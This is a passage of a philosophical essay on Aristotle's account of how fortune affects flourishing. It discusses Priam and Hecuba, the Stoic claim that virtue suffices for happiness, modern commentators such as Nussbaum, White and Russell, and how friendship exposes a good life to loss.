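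The text offers better evidence against Ross. When Aristotle first mentions Priam, in chapter 9, he says that nobody calls a man *happy* who has such luck and dies wretchedly, using the verb for flourishing. A defender of Ross could answer that Aristotle is only reporting what people think. *Permanent Happiness* (Irwin 1999) does treat the remark as part of a common view that happiness is unstable because ill fortune can destroy it. Aristotle later corrects that view by insisting that happiness is fairly stable, but he never says that people are wrong about Priam.

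Aristotle also switches freely between "blessed" and "happy". His argument about wretchedness starts from the claim that no *blessed* person can become wretched and ends with the claim that the *happy* person cannot. In Book 9, Nussbaum notes, he asks whether the happy person needs friends, reports an argument that the blessed do not, and answers that the happy person does. In chapter 12 of Book 1, he says that people call the gods "blessed and happy" and that they call happiness itself blessed. English readers can easily miss this because some translators use "happy" for both words. "Blessed" may still be the grander term, since it is associated with the gods, but it need not refer to a different condition.

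In the sentence after the one about Priam, Aristotle says that many great misfortunes can dislodge a person from *eudaimonia*, and that the person will not quickly become *eudaimōn* again. This seems decisive, because a person can become *eudaimōn* again only after losing *eudaimonia*.

Outside Book 1, the most important passage is the remark in Book 7, chapter 13, about the good man on the rack, or on the wheel, as Nussbaum has it. Aristotle thinks it is just as much nonsense to call a good man happy when he falls into "great misfortunes", which plainly covers Priam. The word for "happy" is again *eudaimōn*, so if Ross is right, Aristotle believed the very thing he calls nonsense. (Book 7 also belongs to the *Eudemian Ethics*, another of Aristotle's treatises, and he may have written it for that work. This slightly weakens it as evidence about Book 1.)

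Nussbaum's reading is therefore the better one. Priam stops flourishing, although he does not become wretched. Aristotle has no name for this condition, in which Priam is still a good man but can do very little. Jimenez attributes the damage to Priam's helplessness, because he was too old to respond to the destruction around him and all he could still do well was endure it. This is a little too strong for Homer's Priam, who crosses the enemy lines at night to ransom Hector's body from Achilles, one of the bravest things anyone does in the *Iliad*. But that act does not restore his life of ruling and raising a family.

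Aristotle's view of Priam's decades before the war is less clear. If misfortune ended Priam's flourishing, he must have been flourishing earlier, yet Aristotle also agrees with those who refuse to call him happy. Aristotle could hold both views by distinguishing a flourishing period from a flourishing life and saying that Priam had only a flourishing period.

### Whether luck can damage character

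Aristotle's claim that a good person can never become wretched depends on his premise that a good person will never do hateful things. If misfortune can make good people bad, the claim fails, and bad luck can do more harm than it did to Priam.

Euripides' *Hecuba* seems to show how far bad luck can damage a good life. At the start of the play Hecuba, Priam's widow and once a queen, is a slave in the Greek camp. The Greeks sacrifice her daughter Polyxena at Achilles' tomb, and the girl dies so bravely that Hecuba takes some comfort in it. She reflects that a noble person's goodness lasts, "its nature uncorrupted / By any shock or blow". Then she learns that her youngest son is dead too. She and Priam had sent him for safety, with some gold, to their friend Polymestor, king of Thrace, who murdered him for it. Hecuba lures Polymestor and his two small sons into her tent, where she and the other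 women kill the boys and blind him. He predicts that she will turn into a dog.

Nussbaum ends her book with *The betrayal of convention*, a reading of this play. She thinks Hecuba's speech about nobility is mistaken. On her reading, good character includes a readiness to trust other people and the customs that bind them, and Polymestor, a guest-friend, betrayed Hecuba where her trust was greatest. Hecuba then stops trusting anyone and treats other people as instruments of her revenge. She is still clever and determined, but Nussbaum finds in her only "the shell of character", because virtues such as justice and generosity need a community to exist. Priam lost only the opportunity to act well, whereas Hecuba also lost her good character.

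According to *Euripides' Hecuba as Imperial Drama*, critics of the play are divided between those who see a mother rightfully avenging her son and those who see her character deteriorate. Hecuba first asks Agamemnon, the Greek commander, to punish the murderer, Polymestor. Agamemnon sympathises but is afraid of what his army will think. When he later judges the case, he decides against Polymestor. This makes blinding Polymestor easier to defend as rough justice, but it doesn't excuse killing his two children. Even on Nussbaum's reading, a tragedy can show only that such a collapse of character is intelligible, not how often real people suffer one.

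Aristotle gives the general idea some support in the *Rhetoric* (II.13), where he describes old people as suspicious because experience has taught them distrust, and as small-minded because life has humbled them. If decades of ordinary disappointment can change people this way, a catastrophe might do it in days. But he is sketching typical audiences for public speakers, and he doesn't say that people of complete virtue change like this.

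#### Harris on breaking down out of love

George Harris (1997) argues in *Dignity and Vulnerability* that misfortune can break people because their character is good. He opposes the view, which he traces from the Stoics through Christianity to Kant, that people who give way under pressure always do so for lack of strength. He counts people as broken when they can no longer function as agents, for example because of severe depression, debilitating shame or loss of the will to live.

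Harris sorts breakdowns by what would have prevented them. A malignant breakdown is due to a vice. An alcoholic who loves his family, for example, may break down because he can't be trusted with their welfare, when more self-control would have saved him. A nonvicious breakdown involves no vice, but greater virtue would have prevented it, as when a decent young soldier breaks down on a Normandy beach in 1944 because he lacks exceptional courage. In a benign breakdown, the stress comes from caring about someone, no vice contributes, and no exceptional virtue would have helped. Only caring less would have prevented it, and that would have made the person worse.

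The idea depends on a contrast between courage and love. Courage helps people deal with stress and never produces it, so more courage always helps. Love produces stress when someone can do nothing for a person they love, and loving that person more makes the stress worse. Harris compares human character both to diamonds, which people admire for their strength, and to wine, which would not be wine if it could never turn to vinegar. But he thinks a loving mother disabled by grief after her child's death is no less good than before, whereas a wine that has begun to turn is worth less.

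In Nussbaum's reading, Hecuba becomes a worse person, while Harris's mother remains a good person who has stopped functioning. Aristotle could therefore accept Harris's argument that misfortune can also impede activity from inside the person, and still claim that good people never do hateful things.

Harris also probably proves less than he wants to. He argues that we couldn't describe the soldier as loving and respectful if he later shrugged off the deaths he caused. Harris is right, but this shows only that a caring person must suffer, and he himself insists that suffering, however intense, is different from breaking down. A parent whose child has died might grieve terribly and still get the other children to school. To show that the disposition to break down is part of love, Harris would have to show that this parent loved the dead child less, and there is no reason to believe that. He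 has a good case for the more modest claim that someone can break down from grief without having any fault of character.

#### The reply that virtue is hard to lose

Aristotle would probably answer that Nussbaum underestimates how settled a virtue is. In Book 2 he says that acting virtuously requires a firm and unchangeable state of character, which takes years of practice to form. Jimenez describes virtue as a shield. Virtuous people know that doing something shameful is worse than suffering something painful, and the pleasure they take in acting well makes up for many losses. They would rather die than do some things, whatever the pressure. Aristotle's example is Alcmaeon, who kills his mother in a lost play of Euripides to escape his father's curse. Aristotle thinks he should have faced death instead.

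Jimenez also highlights Aristotle's view that misfortune *reveals* character. Time and hardship show who was a real friend and who only found the friendship useful, and war shows who is brave. A follower of Aristotle could say that the murder of Hecuba's son likewise exposed a weakness in her that prosperity had hidden.

Sometimes a person who collapses under misfortune was never fully virtuous. But this fails as a general reply, because if every collapse counts as proof of incomplete virtue, nothing could count against the claim that virtue is secure. The claim would be true by definition and would offer no comfort to people whose virtue is real but incomplete, which is everyone we know.

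Virtue does not protect against every kind of harm either. In Book 3 Aristotle says that the more virtuous and happy a man is, the more the thought of death will pain him, because his life is most worth living and he knows what he is losing. Aristotle believes he will still be brave. So Aristotle agrees with Harris that good people can have more to lose, but disagrees about whether the loss will break them. His claim that virtue is durable is reasonable as a description of what usually happens, but he gives no argument that rules out exceptions under the worst conditions.

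We can admit that misfortune can do such damage without treating its victims as passive. In a later passage on tragic compassion, Nussbaum argues that people are agents and often also victims, and that "only the capacity for agency makes victimhood tragic." Hecuba's fall, for example, is terrible because she was once capable of much better.

### People who succeed without knowing why

Good luck raises a different problem, because some people seem to do well without being wise. Aristotle discusses them in a difficult chapter of the *Eudemian Ethics* (VIII.2 in some editions, VII.14 in others). Johnson, in *Luck in Aristotle's Physics and Ethics*, sets out its argument by elimination. Lucky people do not succeed through practical wisdom or skill, because people who have these can explain what they do, and the lucky can't. In navigation, for example, the cleverest pilots are not the luckiest.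 A god does not steer them either, as an excellent pilot might bring a badly built ship safely home, since it would be absurd for a god to love unwise people. Aristotle concludes that they must be lucky by nature. He compares them to people who can sing without having learned how, because their impulses point them in the right direction without any reasoning.

The conclusion is odd, because nature works regularly and luck does not. Johnson explains it through the *Physics*, where Aristotle defines luck as an incidental cause of the sort of result people normally bring about on purpose. For example, a man goes to the market, meets someone who owes him money, and collects the debt. His trip is only an incidental cause of his being paid, because he went for another reason. Luck in this sense is real, although every lucky event also has ordinary causes in someone's nature or choices.

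Scholars disagree about how much such luck can achieve. Anthony Kenny denies that the chapter is about happiness, because he thinks Aristotle would never have agreed that luck alone could bring true happiness. Johnson thinks the chapter is about exactly that possibility. Aristotle opens by saying that wisdom is not the only thing that produces "doing-well and virtue", as Johnson quotes the Greek. Nussbaum quotes a slightly different wording, "acting well according to excellence", which is close to Aristotle's definition of flourishing. She takes it as further evidence that flourishing depends on fortune.

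Kenny is right about the pilots. A pilot who brings a ship home without knowing how isn't exercising practical wisdom, so on Aristotle's definition his success can't amount to flourishing, however often he repeats it. It can only supply the money and safety that virtuous activity needs. But Johnson is right that luck also affects whether people become virtuous. At the end of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that nature's contribution to making people good is not up to us, and that those who have it are truly fortunate. He adds that arguments will not improve students unless habit has first prepared their souls, as a farmer prepares soil for seed. Children choose neither their temperament nor the people who train them. Johnson quotes an ancient story that Thales, or perhaps Socrates, used to thank luck that he was born a human and not a beast, a man and not a woman, and a Greek and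 not a barbarian.

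## The opposing view: virtue is enough for happiness

Aristotle conceded that flourishing depends partly on luck, but philosophers before and after him held otherwise. Socrates, as Plato portrays him, argues that wisdom is all a person needs to be happy. The Stoics, whose school Zeno of Citium founded in Athens about twenty years after Aristotle's death, held that virtue is enough. Both accepted that good people fall ill, go into exile and lose their children, but denied that such misfortunes can stop them from flourishing. A good person would then be self-sufficient in the strong sense of needing nothing outside their own control.

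### Socrates on using goods well

In Plato's *Euthydemus*, Socrates asks a boy called Cleinias how people become happy. They agree that happiness takes many good things, and their list is much like Aristotle's, with wealth, health, beauty, good birth, power and honour alongside the virtues and wisdom. Socrates then pretends to remember that they left out good fortune, which everybody considers the greatest good, but says it is already on the list because wisdom *is* good fortune. He argues that trained flute-players have the most success with flutes, and wise pilots at sea, and concludes that a wise person has no need of luck. This is a poor argument, since storms sink good pilots too. Johnson points out that the pilots in Aristotle's chapter on lucky people come from this passage.

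Socrates then gives a much better argument:

1. Good things make people happy only if they benefit them.
2. Nobody benefits from merely having something. Food does nothing for a person who doesn't eat it, and a carpenter gains nothing from tools and timber that he never touches.
3. Using things isn't enough either, because using them wrongly does more harm than leaving them alone.
4. Knowledge is what enables people to use things rightly, whether the thing is wood, money or health.
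5. So wealth, health and the rest are neither good nor bad in themselves. Only wisdom is good, and only ignorance is bad.

Socrates accepts the odd consequence that foolish people are better off poor, weak and obscure, and even cowardly and slow, because they will then do less and make fewer mistakes. This is less odd in the case of tyrants, who would do less harm if they were lazy.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, which show that people need wisdom to benefit from other goods, but not that wisdom benefits anyone without them. A skilled carpenter, for example, can't build anything without wood. Just before the conclusion, Plato has Socrates say that wealth and health are "greater goods" than their opposites when wisdom guides them. If so, a wise person in good health is better off than a wise person in pain, which is roughly what Aristotle thought.

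Daniel Russell draws a distinction that makes the conclusion easier to understand. His book *Plato on Pleasure and the Good Life* rests on a contrast between "additive" and "directive" conceptions of happiness, according to its review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. On an additive conception, people are happy because of the good things in their lives. On a directive one, they are happy because of the wisdom with which they direct everything in their lives, good and bad. If happiness is directive, money and health are only materials, and the quality of a life depends on the person shaping it. The carpenter still needs wood, but the Stoics reply that people always have something to work with, because illness and poverty can also be handled well or badly.

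### Only virtue is good

The fullest surviving account of the Stoic argument is by a Roman who did not accept it. Cicero, in *De Finibus* (45 BC), has the statesman Cato present it in Book 3. Its main steps are:

1. Only virtue is good, and only vice is bad.
2. A person who has everything good and nothing bad is happy.
3. Health, wealth and reputation are therefore "indifferent", meaning that they form no part of happiness, although people usually have reason to select them.
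4. Virtue consists in selecting well among such things, and not in getting what one selects.
5. Selecting well is up to the person who selects.
6. So a virtuous person is happy whatever happens.

This view depends almost entirely on the claim that only virtue is good. Cato argues that whatever is good is praiseworthy, and that only what is honourable is praiseworthy. He knows that opponents will deny the first premise, so he tries to establish it in steps: what is good is desirable, what is desirable is pleasing, what is pleasing is esteemed, and so on up to praise. But people can be pleased by good eyesight, and prize it, without thinking that anyone deserves praise for having it.

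Cato also argues that misfortune can't be evil, because brave people despise it and nobody can despise what they believe to be evil. Aristotle would reject this description of brave people. His courageous man knows that wounds and death are bad and faces them anyway, which seems braver than not minding them.

A more attractive part of Cato's case is his account of how people come to care about virtue. He says that newborns reach for what keeps them healthy before they have felt any pleasure or pain, and that all adults would prefer a sound body to an equally useful deformed one. As people learn to reason, they notice an order and consistency in good choices, and come to value this far more than the things they choose. Cato compares this to meeting someone through an acquaintance and becoming fonder of the new friend than of the acquaintance. This is a plausible description of moral development.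 But people can prefer a new friend and still care about the old one, and Cato's argument requires that health contribute nothing to happiness.

#### Preferred indifferents and the archer

Aristo of Chios, an early Stoic, concluded that nothing matters except virtue and vice. Cato answers that this would throw life into confusion and leave wisdom without a function, because there would be no grounds for choosing one thing over another. Zeno avoided the problem by calling health, wealth and the like "preferred" indifferents, and their opposites "rejected". He took the word "preferred" from royal courts, where people spoke of promoting courtiers but never the king. In the same way, health ranks high among the things people select but is not in the same class as virtue.

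So a Stoic will go to the doctor, save money and look after the children, and will be happy even if all these efforts fail. Cato explains this with the example of an archer who does everything possible to aim straight. On the Stoic view, aiming straight is the archer's ultimate end, while hitting the target is only something to select, because a gust of wind can blow a perfect shot off course.

An obvious objection is that archers aim carefully because they want to hit the target. One ancient critic said that if it makes no difference whether people get what they select, selecting it is "empty and vain". The Stoics could reply that wisdom resembles dancing or acting more than navigation, since the point of a dance is the dancing itself rather than arriving somewhere. Games offer some support for this. A chess player can try their hardest to win and still sincerely think the evening was worthwhile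 because both players played well.

The comparison is much less convincing for the things people care about most. A father who sits up all night with a sick daughter wants her to recover. If she dies, knowing that he did everything he could may comfort him a little, but he would hardly agree that he achieved what mattered.

The Stoics also held that happiness does not increase with time. In Cato's comparison, the merit of a shoe is to fit the foot, and having more shoes or bigger ones does not improve the fit. On this view, a wise person who dies at thirty has missed no happiness. Aristotle thought happiness required a complete life, and most people would agree with him that a good person who dies young has missed something.

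### Why Aristotle's position looked unstable

The Stoics' best argument may be their objection to Aristotle's view. Aristotle and his followers, the Peripatetics, held that virtue is by far the most important thing in a happy life but that other goods also count. Cato doubts that these two claims are consistent. If health and wealth are goods that contribute to happiness, then people who have more of them should be happier. And if pain is an evil, a wise man on the rack cannot be happy.

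The Peripatetics must then say either that enough bad luck will make a virtuous person unhappy, in which case virtue can't guarantee happiness, or that no amount will, in which case it is unclear why they call it bad. R. W. Sharples's *The Sufficiency of Virtue for Happiness*, a study of the ancient dispute, describes a further danger. Someone who admits that poverty makes a good person less happy has begun to think about money as most people do, and will find it harder to insist that a rich and successful man who drinks too much loses more happiness through his drinking than he gains from his wealth.

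Sharples also mentions an observation by Julia Annas, a modern scholar of ancient ethics. If virtue can't make people happy without external goods, but vice can make them unhappy even when they have those goods, then vice looks more powerful than virtue.

The complaint about adding up goods applies to only some Peripatetics. Critolaus, who thought happiness was made up of all the goods together, does seem committed to saying that a good man is happier if he is richer. The narrow account avoids this problem, because on it money beyond what acting well requires adds nothing to happiness. Annas's point isn't decisive either. One hole can sink a ship and no single plank can keep it afloat, but this doesn't make holes more powerful than planks. Happiness may likewise need several things to go right.

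Cato's point about the rack applies to every version of the view. But it is an objection only for people who also believe that virtue guarantees happiness, and Aristotle didn't. Still, he can't say exactly how much misfortune it takes to end a good person's happiness, and the Stoics can reasonably ask why he should be confident that luck rarely ruins a good life once he has conceded that it can.

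### Three ancient replies

Theophrastus, who took over Aristotle's school, argued in his lost book *On Happiness* that a man under torture can't be happy. In another work he praised a line to the effect that fortune, not wisdom, rules human life. Other philosophers were scandalised. Cicero defends him in *Tusculan Disputations*, arguing that anyone who agrees that pain and ruin are evils can't consistently object when Theophrastus adds that good people who suffer them may not be happy.

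Antiochus of Ascalon, who taught Cicero in Athens, proposed a compromise: virtue is enough for a happy life, but the *happiest* life also requires health and other bodily goods. This resembles the distinction that Ross later found in Aristotle's remark about Priam. In Book 5 of *De Finibus*, Cicero's friend Piso defends Antiochus with the cases of two Roman statesmen. Metellus had a brilliant career and left four successful sons alive when he died. Regulus died a prisoner of war, starved and deprived of sleep. Piso thinks that if both were wise, both were happy, but Metellus was happier. A Stoic has to say that they were equally happy, even though Metellus's life is the one a wise person would select.

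Cicero, who is also a character in the dialogue, objects that nobody can be happy but not happy enough. This is a quibble, since a room can be warm enough to sit in and still get warmer. His stronger objection concerns a wise man who is blind, ill, exiled, childless, destitute and on the rack. If these are all evils, Cicero asks, how can Piso call the man happy? He says a jury of ordinary people would never believe Piso or a Stoic, but the Stoic's theory is at least consistent. Cicero compares it to geometry, where anyone who grants the premises must grant everything that follows.

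Piso answers that people describe things by what predominates in them. Farmers don't call a harvest poor because it contains one stalk of wild oats, and virtue outshines all other goods as the sun outshines the stars. This argument might work for a good man with a bad knee, but it doesn't work for Regulus, because suffering filled the rest of his life. Piso also has trouble explaining why Metellus was noticeably happier than Regulus if bodily goods matter so little. Theophrastus's answer is less comforting than Piso's, but it is better.

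The third reply is in a collection of thirty-seven arguments attributed to Alexander of Aphrodisias, although he may not have written it. Several of the arguments compare virtue to playing the flute (more exactly, a pipe). According to one, happiness doesn't consist in having virtue, just as playing doesn't consist in having learned to play. According to another, which Cooper borrowed, a musician who is ill or has the wrong pipes falls short of the goal of his craft.

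Sharples finds an answer in Seneca, the Roman Stoic, who says that a storm hinders a pilot's success but not his work, and even makes his skill easier to see. Gisela Striker, a modern scholar of ancient philosophy, similarly suggests that a virtuoso on a bad instrument may in a sense perform better than a mediocre player on a good one, even if the music sounds worse. She is right if we are judging the player. But musicians also want to make good music, and even a virtuoso can't do that on a cracked flute.

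The Stoics have more trouble with the musician who has no flute at all. David Sedley has suggested that they would think a person who had lost every sense could still be virtuous if they could still reason. The critic can reply that such a person would have virtue but could do almost nothing with it. The Stoic must then either count silent thought as a full human life or admit that virtuous activity depends on the body.

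Some of the other thirty-seven arguments fail against the Stoic position. One is that a wise person would choose virtue with health over virtue alone, so health must add something to happiness. Sharples answers that nobody ever faces this choice, because in any situation selecting health is either right, in which case rejecting it isn't virtuous, or wrong, in which case selecting it isn't. He admits that this makes the Stoic standard harsh, since a man who dives into a dangerous river to save someone, without noticing the lifebelt beside him, has not acted virtuously.

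### What safety costs

Nussbaum thinks that Plato and the Stoics make the good life safe by giving up much of what makes it good. Her main target in *The Fragility of Goodness* is the *Republic*. On her reading, Plato wants the best activities to stay good whatever the circumstances and to stay available. He finds them in philosophical thought about objects that never change, and he judges their value from the standpoint of someone without ordinary human needs, to whom bodily pleasures and attachments look like sources of trouble.

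In *Rational Self-Sufficiency and Greek Ethics*, a severe review of the book, Nicholas White (1988) argues that she conflates being good in all circumstances with being impossible, or at least very hard, to lose. Feeding the hungry could be good in all circumstances, whether or not anyone wants to do it, but a person can still lose the means of doing it overnight. Similarly, philosophy could be good at all times and still be, in White's words, "as fragile as you like".

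White then shows that Plato did think it was fragile. The *Republic* prescribes a long and elaborate education because few people have an aptitude for philosophy and that aptitude is easily spoiled. Even trained philosophers have to guard against influences that would draw them away from philosophy. Plato says watching tragedies can corrupt all but a very few good people. He also believes the body constantly affects how well people reason, unlike Kant, whose rational self seems to stand outside the natural world altogether.

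This objection is serious, because Plato's philosophers depend on good teachers and a decent city, and nobody can secure either by willpower. But White's argument is about whether Plato achieved safety, or even sought it, and doesn't settle whether Plato undervalued love and the body. White allows that someone might make a careful case for a reading like Nussbaum's. He adds that the Stoics and Epicureans show far more explicit concern with fragility than Plato or Aristotle.

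White's distinction applies to the Stoics too. Chrysippus, the third head of their school, admitted that a wise person could lose virtue through melancholia, a severe mental illness, while his predecessor Cleanthes thought virtue could never be lost. If Chrysippus was right, virtue is enough for happiness as long as a person has it, but an illness can take it away. Happiness would then depend on luck in this one respect, even in the most demanding ancient theory of self-sufficiency.

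#### Compassion and external goods

Nussbaum's charge fits the Stoics better than it fits Plato. In her 2002 lecture *Compassion & terror*, she argues that compassion involves judgments as well as feeling. People who feel it think that someone is in a seriously bad way, that the person doesn't deserve all of it, and that the person matters to them. Nobody feels compassion for the loss of a toothbrush. But if the Stoics are right, losing a home or a child is no more an evil than losing a toothbrush, and compassion always rests on a mistake. The Stoic Epictetus accepted this, writing that tragedy comes about "when chance events befall fools."

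In its simplest form, her argument is that compassion is sometimes correct, and that it can be correct only if the external loss is seriously bad, so some external losses are seriously bad. The argument cannot persuade a Stoic, who will deny that compassion is ever correct. But anyone else who adopted the Stoic view would have to believe that the women of Troy, widowed and enslaved, had nothing to grieve about. The argument also does not establish the inclusive account of flourishing, since a narrow reader of Aristotle can say that slavery is terrible because of what it stops people from doing and being.

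Nussbaum supports this point with Seneca's letter on slavery. Seneca tells masters not to beat their slaves or use them for sex. But when a master says scornfully of someone, "He is a slave," Seneca replies that the man's soul may be free and asks whether being a slave will harm him. Nussbaum calls this incoherent, because if slavery doesn't harm the man, neither does beating him, and Seneca has no grounds for forbidding it.

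The Stoics have a partial answer. Cato says that nature binds human beings together and that a good person looks after the common advantage. A master who beats a slave selects badly on another person's behalf and acts viciously, so a Stoic can call the beating wrong. But the Stoic has to explain the wrong entirely by what goes on in the master's mind, while most people would begin with what happened to the slave.

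Nussbaum also explains, sympathetically, why the Stoics went so far. They wanted every human being to have an equal worth that no misfortune could reduce. If worth rose and fell with fortune, the healthy and well-born would be worth more than the hungry. The aim is admirable, but it doesn't require the claim that virtue is enough for happiness. Kant held that all people have equal worth while accepting that happiness also takes money and health.

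Nussbaum finds a further problem in the *Meditations* of the emperor Marcus Aurelius, who trained himself to see a fine dinner as a dead fish and vintage wine as grape juice, and used the same method on sex. Someone who succeeded at these exercises would be hard to hurt, but Nussbaum thinks such a life would be close to death. There would also be very little in it to be fair or generous about.

### Modern defences and the boundaries of the self

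Modern defenders of the Stoic view usually drop its least attractive parts. Sharples notes that Lawrence Becker's *A New Stoicism* (1998) keeps the claim that virtue is enough for happiness but gives up the ancient Stoics' hostility to ordinary emotions. Becker understands virtue as perfected agency, so a wise person is something like a virtuoso at living. His Stoic can weep at a funeral, which removes much of what people find repellent in Marcus but makes the central claim harder to defend. If the mourner is right to grieve, something bad has happened to her, and Becker has to explain how it can be bad enough to grieve over without making her less happy.

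Annas supports the view in a different way, by distinguishing the circumstances of a life, such as a person's health, country and income, from the *living* of that life, which is what the person does with them. She argues that happiness lies in how a person lives. Two sisters may inherit the same money and the same illness and lead very different lives. This is a good reason not to equate happiness with possessions, but it doesn't establish the Stoic conclusion, because some circumstances leave a person able to do very little with them.

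Russell takes the Stoics more seriously than most Aristotelians do. According to a review of his 2012 book *Happiness for Humans* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks Aristotle's view survives the Stoic challenge only if it has a better conception of the self than theirs. He argues that the Stoics have a *formalized* conception, which identifies a person with the power to choose and respond well. That power has the same task whatever it has to work with. Russell prefers an *embodied* conception, in which a person's activities include the particular people and things involved in them.

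*In Defense of a Narrow Drawing of the Boundaries of the Self* (2020) explains the difference with the example of living alongside one's spouse. On the formalized conception, a man whose wife dies continues the same activity, acting wisely, in sadder conditions. On the embodied conception, his activity was living with *her*, so it ends when she dies, however wisely he acts afterwards. Russell can therefore agree with the Stoics that happiness consists in virtuous activity alone, and with Aristotle that luck can destroy it. He can also explain, within the narrow account, why bereavement damages flourishing without having to show that grief makes a person act less well.

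The 2020 article, as its title indicates, defends narrower boundaries for the self than Russell's. Roche, in *Commentary on Russell*, objects that Russell changes the terms of the ancient debate and so doesn't resolve it. Roche also thinks Aristotle needs no rescue, because Aristotle can consistently hold both that wisdom gives other goods their value and that virtuous activity is not enough for happiness.

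Roche is right that Russell hasn't refuted the Stoics. The widower has lost the activity he cared about most, but he is still doing something that he can do well or badly, and a Stoic can insist that only acting well was ever essential to him. But the Stoic then has to regard the widower's marriage as replaceable material for wise conduct, much as a plank is for a carpenter.

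## Friendship and love as goods that depend on other people

Marriage and friendship depend on another person. People lose money and health through accidents and crime, but a husband or a friend can also decide to leave. If flourishing requires such relationships, it is exposed to kinds of luck that a healthy, wealthy hermit does not face. Aristotle thought it did require them. He gave two of the ten books of the *Nicomachean Ethics* to *philia*, usually translated as "friendship", although it also covers the ties between relatives and between fellow citizens. *Aristotle on Friendship* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2023) quotes him, in translation, as saying that nobody would want a friendless life, "even if he had all other good things".

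### Why happy people need friends

In Book 9, chapter 9, Aristotle reports that some of his contemporaries thought supremely happy people need no friends, because such people are self-sufficient and a friend only supplies what they can't get for themselves. Aristotle agrees that happy people don't need friends who are merely useful, and have little need of friends who are merely amusing, since their lives are already pleasant. But his opponents overlook friends who love each other for their character.

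People who are doing well may not need help from friends, but they still need friends to be generous to. Good people want to benefit others, and Aristotle thinks it finer to benefit friends than strangers. This is true, but it makes friends sound rather like a means of being generous. It also gives a philanthropist who spends his life helping strangers little reason to want friends, except that he is missing the finer kind of giving.

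Another of Aristotle's arguments is about watching friends act:

1. Happiness is activity, and good people enjoy observing good actions.
2. People also take pleasure in what is their own.
3. They can observe other people's actions better than their own.
4. A good friend's actions are good and are also, in a way, their own, because a friend is "another self".
5. So a happy person will need good friends.

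In an influential reading, Cooper treats this as an argument about self-knowledge. He supplements it with the *Magna Moralia*, which Aristotle may not have written and which compares a friend to a mirror. People judge their own conduct badly and often blame others for what they do themselves. A friend of similar character lets them see that character from the outside. But people who don't know their own character can't easily tell whether a friend shares it. Perhaps they find out gradually, by doing things with the friend and noticing where they differ.

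Even if the mirror argument works, it makes friends valuable as a means to self-knowledge, and Cooper accepts this consequence. Charles Pinches, in First Things' *Friendship and Tragedy*, quotes a passage in which Cooper considers someone who could know himself, and find his life worth living, without friends. Cooper grants that Aristotle has given such a person no strong reason to make any. Most people aren't like that. Aristotle says it is hard to stay active alone. Learning a language, for example, is harder without a class or a partner.

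Aristotle also argues that friends matter apart from their usefulness, since someone who had every other good would still lack something without them. He says that nobody would choose to have the whole world on condition of being alone, because human beings are political creatures whose nature is to live with others.

The self-sufficient life that Aristotle describes in Book 1, chapter 7 already includes family, friends and fellow citizens. He says this circle needs a limit, because it would never end if it also took in ancestors, descendants and friends' friends, but he puts off saying where the limit falls. The opponents in Book 9 use "self-sufficient" in the stronger sense of needing no one else. In Aristotle's sense, a self-sufficient life can still include people who may fall ill, go to war or quarrel with one another.

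### Friendship as a part of flourishing

Nussbaum ends her treatment of Aristotle with a chapter on relational goods, which exist only between people. She holds that friendship is a *constituent* of flourishing, so a full description of a flourishing human life must mention it, just as a description of a duet must mention the second player. She denies that friendship is merely a means to flourishing, even an indispensable one. A friend's advice is a replaceable means, since a good teacher might give the same advice. On Cooper's reading, we need friends for self-knowledge, which makes them indispensable, but still only as a means.

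Her main argument is about what people can sensibly wish for:

1. To wish someone a good life is to wish for a life which that person could live and still be the same person.
2. Human beings are social by nature.
3. So anyone who lived happily in complete solitude would not be one of us.
4. So a solitary life can't be what we most wish for ourselves or for our friends.

Aristotle says in Book 9, chapter 4 that no one would choose to possess the whole world if he first had to become someone else. Nussbaum concludes from this premise that, if she is social by nature, "the happy solitary will not be identical with me" (quoted in Pinches).

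Taken literally, this is false. A woman who becomes a hermit at fifty is still the same person, with the same body, memories and debts. Nussbaum must mean that a person who no longer wanted any company would have changed so much that we could learn little from her contentment about what is good for us. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the hermit's life is worse than ours. Plato might say that people *ought* to become different, and Nussbaum herself describes the solitary ideal as a Socratic transformation. Her argument will persuade people who already want a recognisably human life. It also shows only that people need company, which they could have without a single close friend.

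In Book 10 of the *Ethics*, Aristotle says that the best life is one of contemplation, and that a wise person can contemplate alone, though perhaps better with colleagues. This raises a further difficulty, which Houston (2020) states in *Divinity, Noēsis, and Aristotelian Friendship*: if people can in principle reach their good apart from any human community, there seems little reason to say that they *need* friends.

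Zena Hitz, in *Aristotle on Self-Knowledge and Friendship*, suggests how Aristotle can reconcile the need for friends with self-sufficiency. People who work together on something good bring each other into their own activity, so a friend no longer supplies something from outside it. She extends this to contemplation, which friends can practise together by reflecting on human nature. This extension applies less well to a scholar who works alone, but it fits the end of chapter 9, where Aristotle says that for human beings living together means sharing discussion and thought, not feeding in the same place as cattle do.

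Hitz's suggestion also helps with the dispute between the narrow and inclusive accounts. The narrow account counts only virtuous activity as part of flourishing, so it can't include a friend as something a person has. But a conversation between friends is an activity, and neither can have it alone. Someone who holds the narrow account can therefore agree with Nussbaum that friendship is part of flourishing, if "friendship" means what friends do together.

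### How friendships end

Anything that can end a friendship can then damage flourishing, and people can't spread this risk across many close friends as an investor spreads money across many companies. Aristotle argues in chapter 10 that close friendship is possible only with a few people, because friends spend their days together, and nobody can divide themselves among a crowd or celebrate with one friend while mourning with another. Someone with three close friends will therefore feel the loss of any one of them.

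Friends can die, move away, change, betray each other or simply stop caring. Of each danger we can ask whether friendship could exist without it. If it could, the danger is only the *price* of friendship, meaning that people can't in practice have the good without the risk, although the risk contributes nothing to it. If it couldn't, exposure to the danger is *part* of the good, as danger is part of courage. (Whether exposure can also make a good worth more is a separate question.)

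Friends risk losing each other to death, but friendship does not depend on their being mortal. Two immortal friends could still talk, work together and enjoy each other's successes. They could never die for each other, which Aristotle thinks a good person will do for friends if necessary, but most mortal friends never do so either. He also says that one mark of a friend is wishing the other person to exist and live, for that person's own sake, so it would be odd if friendship depended on the other person's eventual death.

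Distance separates some friends, while others live on the same street all their lives. In Book 8 of the Nicomachean Ethics, Aristotle says that distance interrupts the activity of friendship without ending the friendship, but that a long absence seems to make people forget it. If living together means sharing discussion and thought, a weekly telephone call preserves more of a friendship than he could have foreseen.

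Friendships can end because a friend's character changes, for worse or for better. In chapter 3 of Book 9, Aristotle says that if a friend turns out to be bad, a good person should try to reform him and may give him up if he is past reforming. If instead one friend grows up and the other remains a child in intellect, they will no longer enjoy the same things, and all that remains is some consideration for the sake of old times. Aristotle also says that good friends improve each other, which requires them to be open to change, and they may improve at different speeds or in different directions. Friendship therefore includes the possibility of growing apart for anyone whose character is still developing.

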